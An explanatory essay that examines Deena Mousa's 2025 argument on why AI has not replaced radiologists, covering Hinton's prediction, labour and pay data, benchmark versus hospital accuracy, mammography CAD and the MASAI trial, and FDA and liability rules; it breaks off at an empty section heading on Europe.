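# Why AI has not replaced radiologists: Deena Mousa's 2025 essay in Works in Progress

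## What did Hinton predict, and what does the essay say happened instead?

A radiologist is a physician who interprets medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, and reports on them to the doctor treating the patient. A radiologic technologist usually positions the patient and runs the scanner. In the United States, a radiologist trains for ten or eleven years after college: four of medical school, one of general medicine, four of residency (supervised work in a hospital) and one or two in a subspecialty. A "read" is one interpretation of a scan, ending in a report. A "finding" is evidence in an image that helps to identify or rule out a disease, such as a lung nodule or a cracked rib.

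On paper, radiology looks like one of the easiest medical jobs to automate. The images are already digital, much of the work is recognising patterns, and answers can often be checked against a biopsy result or the agreement of several experts. Developers can build a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers, and score a model and a doctor on the same cases. The usual scores are sensitivity, the share of people with a condition who are correctly flagged, and specificity, the share of people without it who are correctly cleared. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 have pneumonia. A model that flags 90 of them and clears 810 of the other 900 has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent each, but it also wrongly flags 90 people who don't have pneumonia.

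### The 2016 statement

On 27 October 2016, Geoffrey Hinton spoke on a panel at "Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence", a conference held by the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme at the University of Toronto. Hinton is a pioneer of deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff but has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get far more experience.

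The transcript in *Is the singularity near*, a page on a teaching site about MRI, includes a sentence that many retellings drop: "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Hinton repeated the ten-year hedge to the physician and writer Siddhartha Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*. The opening of a 2025 New York Times feature on the prediction, reprinted in The Star as *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*, omits it. By September 2026, the forecast was being retold in even stronger terms. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, described it as a claim that AI would completely replace radiologists within five years and that medical schools should stop admitting students, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿*. Hinton had not gone quite that far, though his comparison of radiologists to a coyote already over the edge of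 a cliff leaves little doubt that he expected their jobs to disappear.

The missing sentence moves the deadline from 2021 to 2026. It also gives a reason for the advice, which is that existing radiologists could cover the years until then. A student who entered medical school in the autumn of 2016 would have finished training in 2026 or 2027, just as the slower forecast reached its deadline. So the advice made sense if reading scans was more or less the whole job and the number of scans would not outgrow the number of people available to read them.

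The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, separates the prediction from the advice. The prediction, that AI would take over the diagnostic task, lay within Hinton's expertise. Whether to stop training radiologists depended on many things that did not. Gans recalls that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling himself. He and his co-authors later worked through it in their book *Prediction Machines*, and listed five tasks that would stay with people in the short and medium term:

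- choosing the image
- using live images during procedures
- interpreting the machine's output
- training machines on new technologies
- overruling the machine, perhaps because of something it had no way of knowing

They left open whether radiologists would be the people doing these things.

Gans's wording of the prediction is somewhat stronger than Hinton's. Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists, whereas Gans described AI "eliminating the need for human intervention" in diagnosis. A model can outscore a doctor on a benchmark long before a hospital can do without the doctor, so much of the argument over whether Hinton was wrong depends on which claim people mean.

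### What Hinton has said since

Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In 2023 he predicted that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, according to a radiology resident writing in The New Republic in October 2024. The resident complained that predictions of this kind "can always be updated", however often they fail.

Hinton's best-known revision of his prediction appeared in the New York Times on 14 May 2025. He told the reporter Steve Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about timing but not direction. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported in *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* that he now expected "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to interpret most images, more efficiently and more accurately. The narrower prediction is easier to defend, but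 it supports his advice to stop training radiologists only if they do little besides analyze images.

He went further in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, where he called the forecast "a bad prediction." He said that health care is elastic. Demand is elastic when a drop in price or waiting time increases it by a larger percentage than the drop itself, so cheaper or faster reads can bring in enough extra scans to keep everyone busy. He also admitted that he had not known what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the profession on a former student with a medical degree who did not particularly like people and had found a job interpreting scans all day.

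Hinton still expects AI to do nearly all the reading eventually, with radiologists consulted on "a few very tricky cases" and otherwise doing other work, such as discussing treatment. That is closer to his 2016 claim than the partnership he described in 2025. When asked whether there would be more or fewer radiologists, he said he did not know for sure. He also remembered making the original remark in a lecture at a hospital, not as a public statement. A video shows him making it at the conference, but he may well be remembering an earlier occasion, since he told the Toronto audience that he had said the same thing at a hospital and that it "didn't go down too well".

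### Mousa's essay

Deena Mousa, a lead researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published *AI isn't replacing radiologists* on 25 September 2025 in the newsletter of the magazine Works in Progress. The magazine's title for the essay is *The algorithm will see you now*. Mousa treats radiology as the field where AI should cause mass replacement first, but observes that demand for human radiologists is "higher than ever". She gives three reasons. First, models that beat radiologists on benchmarks do worse in hospitals. Second, regulators and malpractice insurers are reluctant to approve or cover autonomous tools, which can issue a result without a physician reading the image. Most products are assistive, so a physician must review their output. Third, reading scans takes up a minority of a radiologist's time, so even an excellent model replaces only part of the job, and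 it may create more work by making scans quicker and cheaper. Mousa is describing the first years of a technology's spread, and acknowledges that sharp increases in AI capabilities could change the outcome.

### Residency places, vacancies and headcount

The claim about demand rests on figures for training places, vacancies and pay, and these are not equally solid.

Mousa writes that American programs offered a record 1,208 residency positions "across all radiology specialties" in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024. The number is right, but it covers only diagnostic radiology, according to AuntMinnie's (2026) table of results from the match, the annual process that assigns new doctors to residencies. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) gives a total of 1,451, which includes interventional radiology, in which doctors use imaging to guide procedures, and some smaller programs. Diagnostic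 positions rose again in March 2026, to 1,239.

That is another record, but diagnostic radiology has only kept pace with the growth in residency places across medicine. Both grew by 2.6 percent that year, as Garvey (2026) reported in *Largest Match Day on record*. In 2025, diagnostic radiology grew by 4 percent and medicine as a whole by 4.2 percent. Integrated interventional programs grew faster, from 202 places to 238 in 2026. Software that reads images can do less of the work in interventional radiology than in any other branch of the specialty.

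However, the number of applicants for the main group of diagnostic places, which begin in the second year after medical school, fell from 2,014 in 2023 to 1,759 in 2025 and 1,741 in 2026. Francis Deng, a neuroradiologist at Johns Hopkins who follows the match, told Radiology Business that fierce competition in earlier years had probably put off weaker candidates, and that uncertainty about AI was another likely factor. Hospitals have ignored Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but it may have discouraged some students. The effect so far is small. The 2026 match left 25 of the 1,239 diagnostic places unfilled, compared with 4 of 1,162 in 2024.

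Mousa says vacancy rates are at all-time highs but gives no figure. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the recruiting platform RadBoard counted 7,469 active job postings for radiologists in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. This suggests a real shortage, but a count of postings is not a vacancy rate, since employers and recruiters can advertise the same job, and a single month cannot establish a record. Rankings by Doximity, a network for physicians, also suggest a shortage. They placed radiology tenth among specialties by demand in 2025 and seventh among the most recruited a year later. Technologists are scarce too, and *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer of them than its size would predict.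 But they are a separate labour market, so that figure has no bearing on whether AI replaces radiologists.

The number of radiologists has grown slowly. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States has about 10 percent more active radiologists than a decade ago. Stempniak noted in *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has expanded its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016, to 400. However, a single hospital can grow by hiring from others. Headcount is also slow to reflect changes in demand, because residency places limit how many people can enter the profession and those already in it have spent a decade qualifying. A fall in demand would probably affect pay and vacancies first.

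### Why the pay figures disagree

Mousa puts radiologists' average income in 2025 at $520,000, the second highest among medical specialties and over 48 percent above the 2015 level. The income and rank match a survey by the medical news site Medscape, but Medscape corrected both in July 2025, more than two months before the essay appeared. It had found errors in its statistical model and changed the average to $526,000 and the rank to third, as Stempniak (2025) reported in *Medscape drops radiology to 3rd highest paid specialty*. The correction does not weaken her argument, because the average went up.

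Medscape's next survey put radiologists' average earnings at $571,000 for 2025, up 9 percent, and Fortune reported that figure. Stempniak's *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year* says the survey included about 177 radiologists, so a few unusually high earners could change the average noticeably. The figure is easy to confuse with Doximity's $571,749 for 2024, which Allegretto (2025) reported in *Doximity*. Doximity's average for 2025 is $609,684, according to AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025* (2026).

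Official wage statistics are far lower. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics put the mean wage of radiologists at $353,960 in May 2023. WageDex's *Career Outlook*, which republishes the bureau's data, gives a median of about $421,000 for May 2025.

| Survey | Period | Radiologists' pay | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medscape, corrected | 2024 | $526,000 (mean) | Stempniak |
| Medscape | 2025 | $571,000 (mean) | Stempniak |
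| Doximity | 2024 | $571,749 (mean) | Allegretto |
| Doximity | 2025 | $609,684 (mean) | AuntMinnie |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | May 2023 | $353,960 (mean) | BLS |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | May 2025 | about $421,000 (median) | WageDex |

The figures differ mostly because each survey covers different people and counts different income as pay. Medscape asks full-time physicians for salary, bonuses and other income such as a share of profits. Doximity includes only physicians who work at least 40 hours a week, and adjusts for location, experience and hours (Advisory Board, 2026). The government figure covers employees' wages, so it leaves out the profits of radiologists who own part of their practice. It probably includes trainees too, because the lowest-paid tenth earned $79,760 or less, which is closer to a resident's salary than a specialist's. Comparing figures from different surveys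 can show a raise or a pay cut that nobody received, so the only safe comparison is from one year to the next within a single survey. In Doximity's survey, radiologists' pay rose quickly in 2025, by 6.6 percent compared with 2 percent for all physicians.

Most of the 48 percent increase in radiologists' pay that Mousa cites over ten years is inflation. Doximity (2026) calculates that the average physician's 2025 pay of $438,269 was worth $332,976 after adjusting for eight years of inflation, which implies that prices rose by about 32 percent. Radiologists still made a real gain over a period in which physicians as a group lost nearly 3 percent of their purchasing power.

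### Cleared devices and devices in use

Mousa contrasts these signs of demand with the supply of software. Over 700 radiology models have clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and they make up about three-quarters of all medical AI devices. FDA clearance lets a company market a device for a stated use. Her figure was conservative. The New Republic reported that nearly 1,000 AI devices had FDA authorisation by October 2024, at least 76 percent of them for radiology. That is about 760 radiology devices, a year before the essay came out. In 2026 Hinton guessed that the number was "of the order of a hundred", which was far too low.

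Hospitals may buy a product once it is cleared, but clearance does not show that any hospital has bought it or that radiologists there use it. The number of cleared products also does not measure how much of the job software can do, because most models look for a single finding in one type of image. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* describes a demonstration in which a program spotted a break in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away, in a bone it had not been trained on. Vendors typically sell such tools separately, and each can cost a hospital tens of thousands of dollars a year.

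As a result, use of AI varies widely. The Mayo Clinic runs more than 250 AI models, most of them in radiology and cardiology, while the resident who wrote in The New Republic had one rudimentary AI package at the workstation. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists use AI. She also cites a 2025 survey in which only 19 percent of respondents who had begun piloting or deploying AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

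## Why do models that match radiologists on tests do worse in hospitals?

Mousa's first explanation, in Works in Progress, rests on four claims: most models detect only a single finding, they lose accuracy at hospitals that supplied none of their training data, developers train them on unusually clear images, and doctors read scans differently when software prompts them. Research published in 2026 has made much of the claim about single findings outdated, and the claim about doctors has the weakest evidence.

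### One model for each finding

A radiologist looking at a chest CT has to notice anything wrong, not just lung nodules. A hospital would need dozens of single-finding models to cover even a modest part of a radiologist's day, and each would give a separate answer. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of models, by Mousa's figures, but only a minority of American scans. Few products exist for the spine, the thyroid or the blood vessels. Developers need many labelled examples, so they favour common scans. Ultrasound is especially difficult because operators take the images from many angles, with no standard planes.

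In September 2026, DAMO Academy (the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba) and a Zhejiang University hospital published a much broader model, RADAR, in the journal Science. RADAR is a generalist model that recognises 146 findings in 18 abdominal organs and structures on contrast-enhanced CT scans. DAMO says a single-disease model usually takes two years to train because it depends on manual labelling, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026), in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》*. RADAR's developers used reports that radiologists had already written. Their summary, *RADAR*, describes more than 400,000 examinations and 15 million image-text pairs. The software first locates each organ, then links that part of the scan to the report's description of it, so large areas of normal tissue interfere less.

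Merlin, which a Stanford team published in Nature in March 2026, also learned from scans paired with reports. The team trained it on about 15,000 abdominal CT scans and tested it on more than 750 tasks, according to NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026). Merlin matched or beat specialist models on all of them. It also did so on chest scans, although its training data included none.

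Researchers can now build models that cover a wide range of diseases, at least for abdominal CT, but hospitals may still be limited to buying narrower ones. In March, Merlin's developers were still hoping for regulatory approval, starting with its simpler uses. Specialist models may also remain better at detecting the diseases they cover. DAMO describes specialist models as more precise and generalist models as broader in coverage, and *Super-Generalist* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining the two.

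General-purpose chatbots will try to interpret any image. In August 2025, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, gave five of them 50 difficult cases and asked for a single diagnosis for each. Board-certified radiologists scored 83 percent, trainees 45 percent and the best chatbot, GPT-5, 30 percent. Newer models have since replaced all five, so these scores are a poor guide to what chatbots can do now.

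### Accuracy at a second hospital

Mousa opens her essay with CheXNet, a 2017 model that she describes as more accurate than a panel of board-certified radiologists. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and compared it with four Stanford radiologists on 420 images. They measured performance with F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged images that show the disease. The result was more modest than Mousa's description, since CheXNet scored 0.435, above the radiologists' average of 0.387 but below the 0.442 that one of them scored.

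No independent test settled which of the 420 patients had pneumonia. The researchers scored each reader by agreement with all the others, so each radiologist's score depended partly on agreement with CheXNet. The low scores suggest that the radiologists often disagreed with one another about which X-rays showed pneumonia.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet and tested it on X-rays from three hospital systems. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

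| Source of training images | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai, New York | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Accuracy fell significantly in three of the five comparisons. The other two used X-rays from Indiana, of which only 39 showed pneumonia, too few to distinguish a small drop in accuracy from chance.

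The biggest fall, from 0.931 to 0.815, occurred because the 0.931 was misleadingly high. About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of those from NIH, so a model could score well on the mixed set just by recognising which hospital an image came from. A network that the team trained to do this was right more than 99.9 percent of the time. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the combined model on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, both lower than its 0.815 in Indiana.

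The team checked this by building artificial datasets. When both hospitals had the same share of pneumonia cases, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test images. When one hospital had ten times the other's share, the model scored higher on its own test images but not in Indiana. A hospital that bought such a model because of its benchmark score would get worse results than it expected, even if the model had lost no skill.

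The other two significant falls, of about 0.06 and 0.09, are better evidence of a model losing accuracy at other hospitals. Mousa writes that performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals, but that is a worst case. She also reports that, among the models in 2024 whose developers disclosed the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at only one hospital, which is not enough to measure how much accuracy a model will lose elsewhere.

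By their developers' accounts, the newer generalist models stay accurate at other hospitals. RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 across nearly 40,000 real-world examinations, 澎湃新闻 reports, and its developers describe "robust generalization" in internal and external tests at several centres. Merlin's developers report "consistent and strong performance" on more than 44,000 outside scans, according to AuntMinnie's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would*. Averages over so many findings could still hide a serious loss of accuracy on a rare one. NIH notes that Merlin's developers encourage users to train it further on their own data. Mousa goes further, concluding that each hospital must retrain or revalidate a tool before adopting it.

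### Clear images and missing histories

Third, Mousa claims that developers leave out difficult images. They typically keep a scan only if two or three experts agree on it or a pathology result confirms it, and they drop images that are dark, blurred or taken at an odd angle. Models then do best on cases that doctors already find easy. She cites a 2022 study in which a pneumonia model did poorly on mild disease and on other lung conditions that look similar. Training data also include fewer children, women and ethnic minorities, and models tend to be less accurate for them.

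This is less true of models that learn from routine reports. Training RADAR, Merlin and CheXNet did not require a panel of experts to agree on every scan. CheXNet's labels, for example, came from software that searched the text of reports. But if the radiologist who wrote a report missed a finding, it will be missing from the label too.

Test cases are still simpler than hospital cases. For RadLE, Datta and colleagues excluded cases that had several plausible diagnoses or needed laboratory results. The CheXNet comparison used only frontal X-rays, though up to 15 percent of accurate diagnoses require a side view.

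The missing patient history may matter more. In RADAR's main test, 26 radiologists from 14 institutions read scans from 300 patients, and the model beat 23 of them. The three who did slightly better were all senior. For one part of the body, that is close to what Hinton predicted, and it happened just within the ten years he allowed. But the comparison was based on the CT images, and 澎湃新闻 points out that radiologists in a hospital also use the patient's symptoms, medical history and laboratory tests.

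One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mislabels surgical staples as bleeding because they make bright streaks in the image. Anyone who knows the patient has had an operation is unlikely to make that mistake. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite earlier research showing that radiologists read chest X-rays less well without the patient's history. So RADAR's lead would probably shrink against radiologists who had the full record, unless the model could use it too.

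When the same radiologists had RADAR's help, their sensitivity rose by about 10 percent and their reading time fell by 30.7 percent. However, the rise in sensitivity means little unless we also know how many false alarms came with it. The study was also observational, according to Zhejiang University's *Rapid Abdominal Diagnosis With AI & Radiology (RADAR)*, so it did not randomly assign patients to care with or without the model.

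### The first mammography software

Mousa's main historical example is computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a doctor to inspect. Early trials were promising, and the FDA approved it in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying for its use in 2001, and radiologists received $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with it. Mousa writes that by 2010 about 74 percent of American mammograms went through CAD. That figure is plausible, since *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* reports that CAD use rose from 5 percent of digital screening mammograms in 2003 to 83 percent in 2012.

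Even the favourable tests gave reason for caution. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, 31 of them from women who turned out to have cancer. With CAD, they caught 42 percent of the cancers, up from 32 percent, but they also recalled 24 percent of the healthy women for more tests, up from 17 percent. On average, each reader found about three more cancers and raised about six more false alarms, which seems worthwhile on this test set.

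In ordinary screening, only about five women in 1,000 have cancer. At the same rates, CAD would find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women screened and recall about 140 healthy women. The rates would not carry over exactly, since the test used cancers that earlier screening had missed. But a test set with a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening will always understate the number of false alarms for each extra cancer found.

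Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the best-known study of CAD in practice, which covered about 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. At the seven facilities that adopted CAD, the share of women recalled rose from 10.1 to 13.2 percent and biopsies rose by almost 20 percent. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80 to 84 percent, but the radiologists who used CAD saw only 156 women with cancer, so the rise could have been chance. The study gives good evidence of extra false alarms, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

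Fenton's study set off what AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* called "a firestorm of debate". Gromet's rival study found that CAD helped a single reader catch more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. Later evidence was closer to Fenton's findings. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* summarises a study of 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009, in which sensitivity was 85.3 percent with CAD and 87.3 percent without it. Specificity was almost identical, so CAD no longer caused extra false alarms, but it still showed no benefit. Medicare ended the extra payment for CAD in 2018.

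Mousa calls CAD "much worse than another pair of eyes", citing a review in which adding a second human reader caught more cancers but adding CAD did not. She leaves out an English trial that found little difference between the two. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports on 31,057 women in routine screening, most of whose mammograms were read both by one reader with CAD and by two readers. The single reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers, and the two readers found 199. CAD led to slightly more recalls, 3.9 percent against 3.4 percent. Both rates are far below those in the American clinics, so CAD's performance may have depended on how readily local radiologists recalled women without it.

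### Do doctors defer to software more in clinics?

Mousa suggests that CAD disappointed because doctors defer to software in clinics "in a way that they do not in lab settings". This tendency to defer to a machine's output, or to its failure to flag anything, despite other evidence is called automation bias. Her main example is a 2004 study, which she calls a clinical trial, where readers with CAD found barely half of the cancers and a separate group without it found 68 percent.

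*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a laboratory experiment using 60 archived cases with known diagnoses. To see what readers do when the software is wrong, the team included 30 cancers, of which the software had missed 20, about twice its usual miss rate, and did not warn the readers. The team added the second group later to check whether the cases were simply hard, so it could not assign readers at random. Only 12 of the 20 readers in the first group and six of the 19 in the second were radiologists.

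| What CAD did with the cancer | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked it | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

The gap is widest where the software marked nothing, which suggests that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. They had some reason to, because in an earlier evaluation the software had placed about two marks per case, nearly all false, so an unmarked mammogram was unusual and probably normal.

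Part of the gap may have arisen because the readers without CAD were more willing to recall women in general. They also did better on cancers that the software had marked correctly, and they wrongly recalled more healthy women, though neither difference was statistically significant. Alberdi and colleagues say they cannot rule out an artefact of the experiment. They also report that a larger reading trial, in which CAD made errors at a more normal rate, found no significant effect on readers' sensitivity or specificity.

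The experiment is decent evidence of automation bias, but it cannot show that the bias is stronger in clinics, because nobody in it was treating patients. Later experiments have found the bias in laboratories too. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, describe an over-reliance effect, in which people miss more cancers and raise more false alarms when CAD is wrong. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed 26 percent of cancers when the marks appeared automatically and 32 percent when they had to ask for them. But automatic marks raised false alarms from 17 to 30 percent, so the design of the software affects which kind of mistake people make.

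Mousa has better support for the weaker claim that test results can be a poor guide to how doctors will perform with software, whether or not the doctors trust it too much. She cites a study of 27 mammographers whose accuracy on a test set had essentially no correlation with their accuracy on real patients. The study supports the claim if that result is typical.

### The Swedish screening trial

Randomising patients is the best way to find out how doctors and software work together in practice. The Swedish MASAI trial did this with 105,934 women at four screening sites in the country's southwest between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's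 *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas, much as CAD had done.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. If AI were catching dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer of these.

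Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). The results were consistent with anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. That met the trial's goal of showing that AI was no more than 20 percent worse, but did not show that it was better. Sensitivity was clearly higher with AI, at 80.5 percent against 73.8 percent, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. The Swedish clinics found more cancers with no loss of specificity, unlike the early American clinics with CAD, which had more false alarms and no clear gain in cancers found.

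The MASAI trial is a strong reason not to generalise from the software of the 1990s. Automation bias may still have led the Swedish radiologists to miss some cancers, but the software helped them find a larger number. Mousa does not mention the trial, although The Lancet Digital Health had published its results on cancer detection and workload earlier in 2025. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results when its final results appeared.

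The 44 percent reduction in reading workload would not transfer directly to the United States. It came from dropping most second reads, while at least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Most American practices have no second read to drop because they cannot afford a second reader, as Gromet told AuntMinnie during the argument over CAD.

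## Do regulation and liability keep a human reading the scan?

If software sometimes gets better results alone than doctors get using it, one remedy is to let it read scans without a doctor. Mousa's second explanation for why AI has not replaced radiologists is that American regulators and insurers make this very hard.

### What the FDA requires

According to Mousa, the FDA has separate requirements for assistive and autonomous tools. The maker of an assistive tool only has to show that it performs as well as a product already on the market, while the maker of an autonomous tool must also show that it will reject any scan that is blurry, comes from an unusual scanner or is outside its competence. The requirements for autonomous tools are stricter because a hidden software fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

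Mousa's example is IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. When the FDA authorised it in 2018, it became the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image, according to Retinal Physician. The FDA's decision, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, restricts it to one model of camera and to adults with diabetes who have never been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, each at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. One is centred on the optic disc and the other on the macula, though Mousa writes that both are centred on the macula. The software then reports more than mild disease, no more than mild disease, or images too poor to judge. If the images are too poor, the patient must have new photographs or see an eye specialist.

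The maker tested IDx-DR on 900 people at ten primary care sites, with operators who had never photographed an eye before their four hours of training. The software caught 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease (87.4 percent) and cleared 89.5 percent of the rest. Both figures exceeded the preset thresholds of 85 and 82.5 percent. The software gave no result for 33 people, about 4 percent of those whose eyes the expert graders could assess.

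A clinic can easily refer 4 percent of patients to a specialist. It also helps that IDx-DR checks one kind of photograph for one condition, and its label includes a warning that it does not screen for glaucoma or anything else. A chest CT can show dozens of diseases, so it would be much harder to prove that software rejects the scans it should not read.

The FDA classes IDx-DR as an ophthalmic device, not a radiology product, and it brings screening to primary care clinics whose staff may have no training in eye care. That makes it a better precedent for using AI to offer more tests than for using it to replace the people who read them.

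However, autonomous tools can also be cleared by comparison with a product already on the market, once one company has done the hard work of getting the first approved. FDA's *TPLC*, a database of device reviews, shows that since 2018 the agency has cleared retinal products from AEYE Health and from Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, as "substantially equivalent" to an existing device.

American radiology does not appear to have an autonomous product yet. In April 2026 the neuroradiologist Rishi Seth wrote in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk -- it moves it to patients* that the FDA had approved current systems only to support clinicians' decisions. Clearances that September followed the same pattern. DeepHealth's chest X-ray software uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, but Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution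 from DeepHealth* (2026) describes it as computer-aided detection. Imaging Technology News' *Pediatric Bone Imaging Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026) reported that the FDA cleared BoneXpert to support pediatric radiologists, even though its task, estimating a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, is very narrow.

### Does every retrained model need new approval?

Mousa writes that companies must get new approval when they retrain an approved model, so products on the market lag behind the best available models. This would be a serious obstacle, because retraining on local data is an obvious fix for a model that loses accuracy at a new hospital.

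The FDA does not require a new application for every update to a device. In August 2025, about five weeks before the essay appeared, it issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A company describes the updates it expects to make and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews this plan along with the device. The company can then make those updates without a new application for each one, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). Changes outside the plan can still require a new application.

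Even in 2018, the FDA did not require a new application for every change. IDx-DR's maker had to supply a protocol specifying how large a change would require one. But the wait for a new application can be long. The FDA took 269 days to clear version 2.3 of IDx-DR. Mousa is right that regulation can slow updates, but a company that plans its retraining in advance can avoid much of the delay.

### Who pays when the software is wrong?

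Mousa begins her argument about insurance with the cost of diagnostic errors, which account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and radiologists are frequent defendants. Insurers can expect different radiologists' mistakes to be largely independent, but a faulty program could cause the same mistake at every hospital using it at once. Mousa says insurers therefore often limit coverage to interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed. She quotes a typical clause but does not say which policy it comes from.

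The one insurer she names is Berkley, for its "Absolute AI Exclusion". The exclusion is real, but it is weak evidence about malpractice. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, Berkley intends it for three kinds of policy:

- directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against a company's leaders
- errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services
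- fiduciary liability insurance, which covers people who manage benefit plans

The second is the closest to medical malpractice, though insurers usually sell malpractice cover separately. The lawyers who analysed the exclusion expected insurers to use it first in shareholder lawsuits over misleading statements about AI.

The wording also doesn't fit Mousa's argument. It excludes claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", with no exception for software that a physician supervises. In a malpractice policy, it would exclude claims involving the assistive tools that radiologists already use.

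Medical Protection, a British organisation that indemnifies doctors, covers members who use AI as long as a clinician keeps oversight and makes the final decision, according to its *New policy* (2025). It explicitly excludes "fully autonomous" systems. American practice seems less settled. Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, said it had no AI exclusion and would still defend a physician if AI had played a role in a claim. She also said that some other insurers were introducing special terms for practices that rely heavily on AI. Her assurance was about physicians, so it may not apply to a scan that no physician reads.

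The maker can take on the risk instead. Digital Diagnostics carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by IDx-DR's misclassifications if the clinics follow the FDA label exactly. So liability doesn't have to rule out autonomous software, but it adds to the price. The maker of a program that reads every kind of chest CT would be insuring a far larger risk.

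Assistive software creates legal risks too. In a mock-jury experiment described by Medicine@Brown (2025), participants were more likely to side with the patient if AI had found a problem that the radiologist missed. When both had missed a brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did when they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. A radiologist who overrules the software may therefore be taking a legal risk even when the decision is medically sound.

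### Europe lets software clear mammograms alone

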